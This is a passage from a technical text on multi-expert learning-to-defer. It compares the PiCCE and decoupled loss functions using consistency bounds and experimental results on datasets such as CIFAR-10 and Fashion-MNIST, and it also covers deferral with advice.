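The correction also doesn't help when there are many experts. With no fee, its new term disappears, leaving the original loss with one term for every expert who was right. Liu and colleagues proposed another loss, PiCCE, for that problem in 2026. For each record, it keeps only the term for the true label and the term for the highest-scoring expert who was right, so the total weight is never more than 2. In the ImageNet test with cross-entropy, PiCCE's error rate was 42.1% with 4 experts and 41.3% with 20. On Chaoyang with eight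 experts, the error rate was 2.0% with PiCCE and 3.4% without it.

PiCCE is consistent only if, roughly, the best expert is also the one who adds most to any group of the others. Without this condition, training can favor the wrong experts. Suppose two labels are equally likely at some input. Expert A always answers label 1, expert B always answers label 2, and expert C is right 60% of the time on either label. The system should defer to C. But either A or B is right on every record, so the average loss is lower when they share all the experts' weight and C gets none (2.77) than when C ranks first (3.03). A fully trained system therefore picks an option that is right only half the time, whereas one trained with the ordinary weighted loss would defer to C.

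### Estimating each accuracy separately

In April 2026 Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, proposed to end the competition between labels and experts altogether. Their decoupled loss uses a softmax over the labels alone for the label probabilities $\hat\eta$, and a separate yes-or-no estimate $\hat\alpha_j$ of each expert's accuracy. With $t_j=1$ if expert $j$ was right and 0 if not, and $B$ for the yes-or-no loss defined earlier, the loss on a record is

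$$-\log\hat\eta_y(x)+\frac{\lambda}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}B(\hat\alpha_j,t_j).$$

When the loss is at its minimum, every estimate equals the true probability. In the ten-expert case the targets are 0.9 and 0.8, and they would be the same with a hundred experts. The number $\lambda$ sets the total weight of the experts, so adding copies of an expert doesn't give the experts more influence over the network. Known fees can be subtracted from the estimated accuracies when the system chooses. With one expert and $\lambda=1$, this is the loss that Narasimhan and colleagues used for their threshold correction, but the treatment of many experts is new.

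If $u$ is the surrogate excess, the system's extra error rate is at most

$$\max\{\sqrt2,\sqrt{2J/\lambda}\}\,\sqrt u .$$

For ten experts and an excess of 0.01, the bound is 0.14 with $\lambda=10$ and 0.45 with $\lambda=1$. Setting $\lambda=J$ removes $J$ from the formula, but $u$ then sums the estimation errors of all the experts at full weight, so it is harder to keep small. The bound $2\sqrt{Cu}$ for weighted cross-entropy doesn't grow with $J$ either, so the main reasons to prefer the decoupled loss are its targets and its test results.

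One test used CIFAR-10 and simulated experts whose skills overlapped heavily. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column gives the accuracy of each system's own classifier if it never deferred.

| Loss | 8 experts | 16 experts | 32 experts | Classifier alone, 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | 91.8 | 91.9 | 91.9 | 90.8 |
| One-vs-all | 90.1 | 89.0 | 88.0 | 84.4 |
| PiCCE | 85.8 | 86.0 | 85.9 | 88.0 |
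| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0 | 82.7 | 78.3 | 68.0 |
| Weighted cross-entropy | 81.5 | 79.0 | 71.2 | 87.2 |
| Plain classifier, no deferral | 91.0 | 91.1 | 90.8 | 90.8 |

With 32 experts, the weighted cross-entropy system would have gained 16 points by never deferring. Its classifier was a little worse than a plain one, but most of the drop in accuracy came from sending cases to experts who were less accurate than that classifier. With the asymmetric softmax, the main problem was the classifier itself, whose accuracy collapsed as experts were added. Only the decoupled loss beat the plain classifier, and only by about a point.

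Montreuil and colleagues also compared the decoupled loss with weighted cross-entropy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. They copied eight simulated specialists to make groups of 16 and 32. The decoupled loss won all 36 paired comparisons. It still led by 2.2 to 2.5 points when the labels and experts had separate networks, so shared features can't explain the whole difference. In an artificial test with a rare specialist, PiCCE never chose the specialist on cases that a rival expert also got right, while the decoupled system chose the specialist on 99.4% of them. PiCCE lowers the score of every correct expert except the one with the highest current score, so a small early lead can become permanent.

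The gains were much smaller with real people. On CIFAR-10H, which has many human answers for each image, the decoupled system was right on 96.2% of images whether it had 5, 10 or 20 experts. One-vs-all, weighted cross-entropy, PiCCE and the asymmetric softmax scored between 95.3% and 96.0%. An "expert" in this test could be a different person on each image, so the test provides little evidence about whether the system can learn each person's strengths. On Covertype, a forestry dataset with five prediction models as experts, the decoupled system scored 93.4%. Its own classifier would have scored 94.1% on the same cases, so deferral slightly lowered accuracy even with this system.

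The decoupled loss also lacks the main benefit of joint training. Its label part is an ordinary classifier's loss on every case, including those the human will take. In the earlier example with groups A and B, the simple classifier would learn rule 1, and the system would be right on 84% of cases instead of 100%.

### Advice multiplies the deferring actions

In the protocol of Montreuil and colleagues, ten experts and four pieces of advice make $10\times(4+1)=50$ deferring actions. If each of these actions is right 80% of the time and the best label is right 90% of the time, the average weights sum to 41, and the label's ten-point advantage shrinks to a gap of 0.0024 between the targets. With advice, deferring actions are also normally correct on many of the same inputs, because the same expert usually gives the same answer with and without it.

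The March version's constant reduces this problem by giving very little weight to records on which every pair is right. But if even one pair is wrong, the weight of every right pair on that record rises to about 1. With the fifteen pairs in the FEVER test, one record can therefore have fourteen nearly equal weights.

PiCCE would be a poor choice for a menu with advice. In the running example, the human is right on 72% of cases alone and on 84% with advice. Suppose again that advice never makes a right answer wrong. The advised human is then right whenever the unaided human is, so PiCCE gives the advised human all the weight and the unaided human none. That is right if only errors count. But if the advice costs more than 0.12, the unaided human is the better choice, and the trained scores contain no estimate of the unaided human's accuracy.

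Separate estimation keeps both figures, 0.72 and 0.84, so the designer can subtract any fee later. The main method of the October version has the same advantage.

Even when the cost estimates are unbiased, the pair that looks best among many is often one whose cost has been underestimated. Suppose fifteen pairs are equally good and their estimated costs have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.025. The selected pair's estimated cost will be too low by about 0.043 on average, compared with 0.014 for a choice between two. In the running example, the advised human beats label 1 by only 0.05. Errors for the same person under different advice are usually correlated, which makes the effect smaller. A designer can reduce it further by removing advice that is rarely selected, and should measure the system's cost on records not used for training or for choosing the menu.
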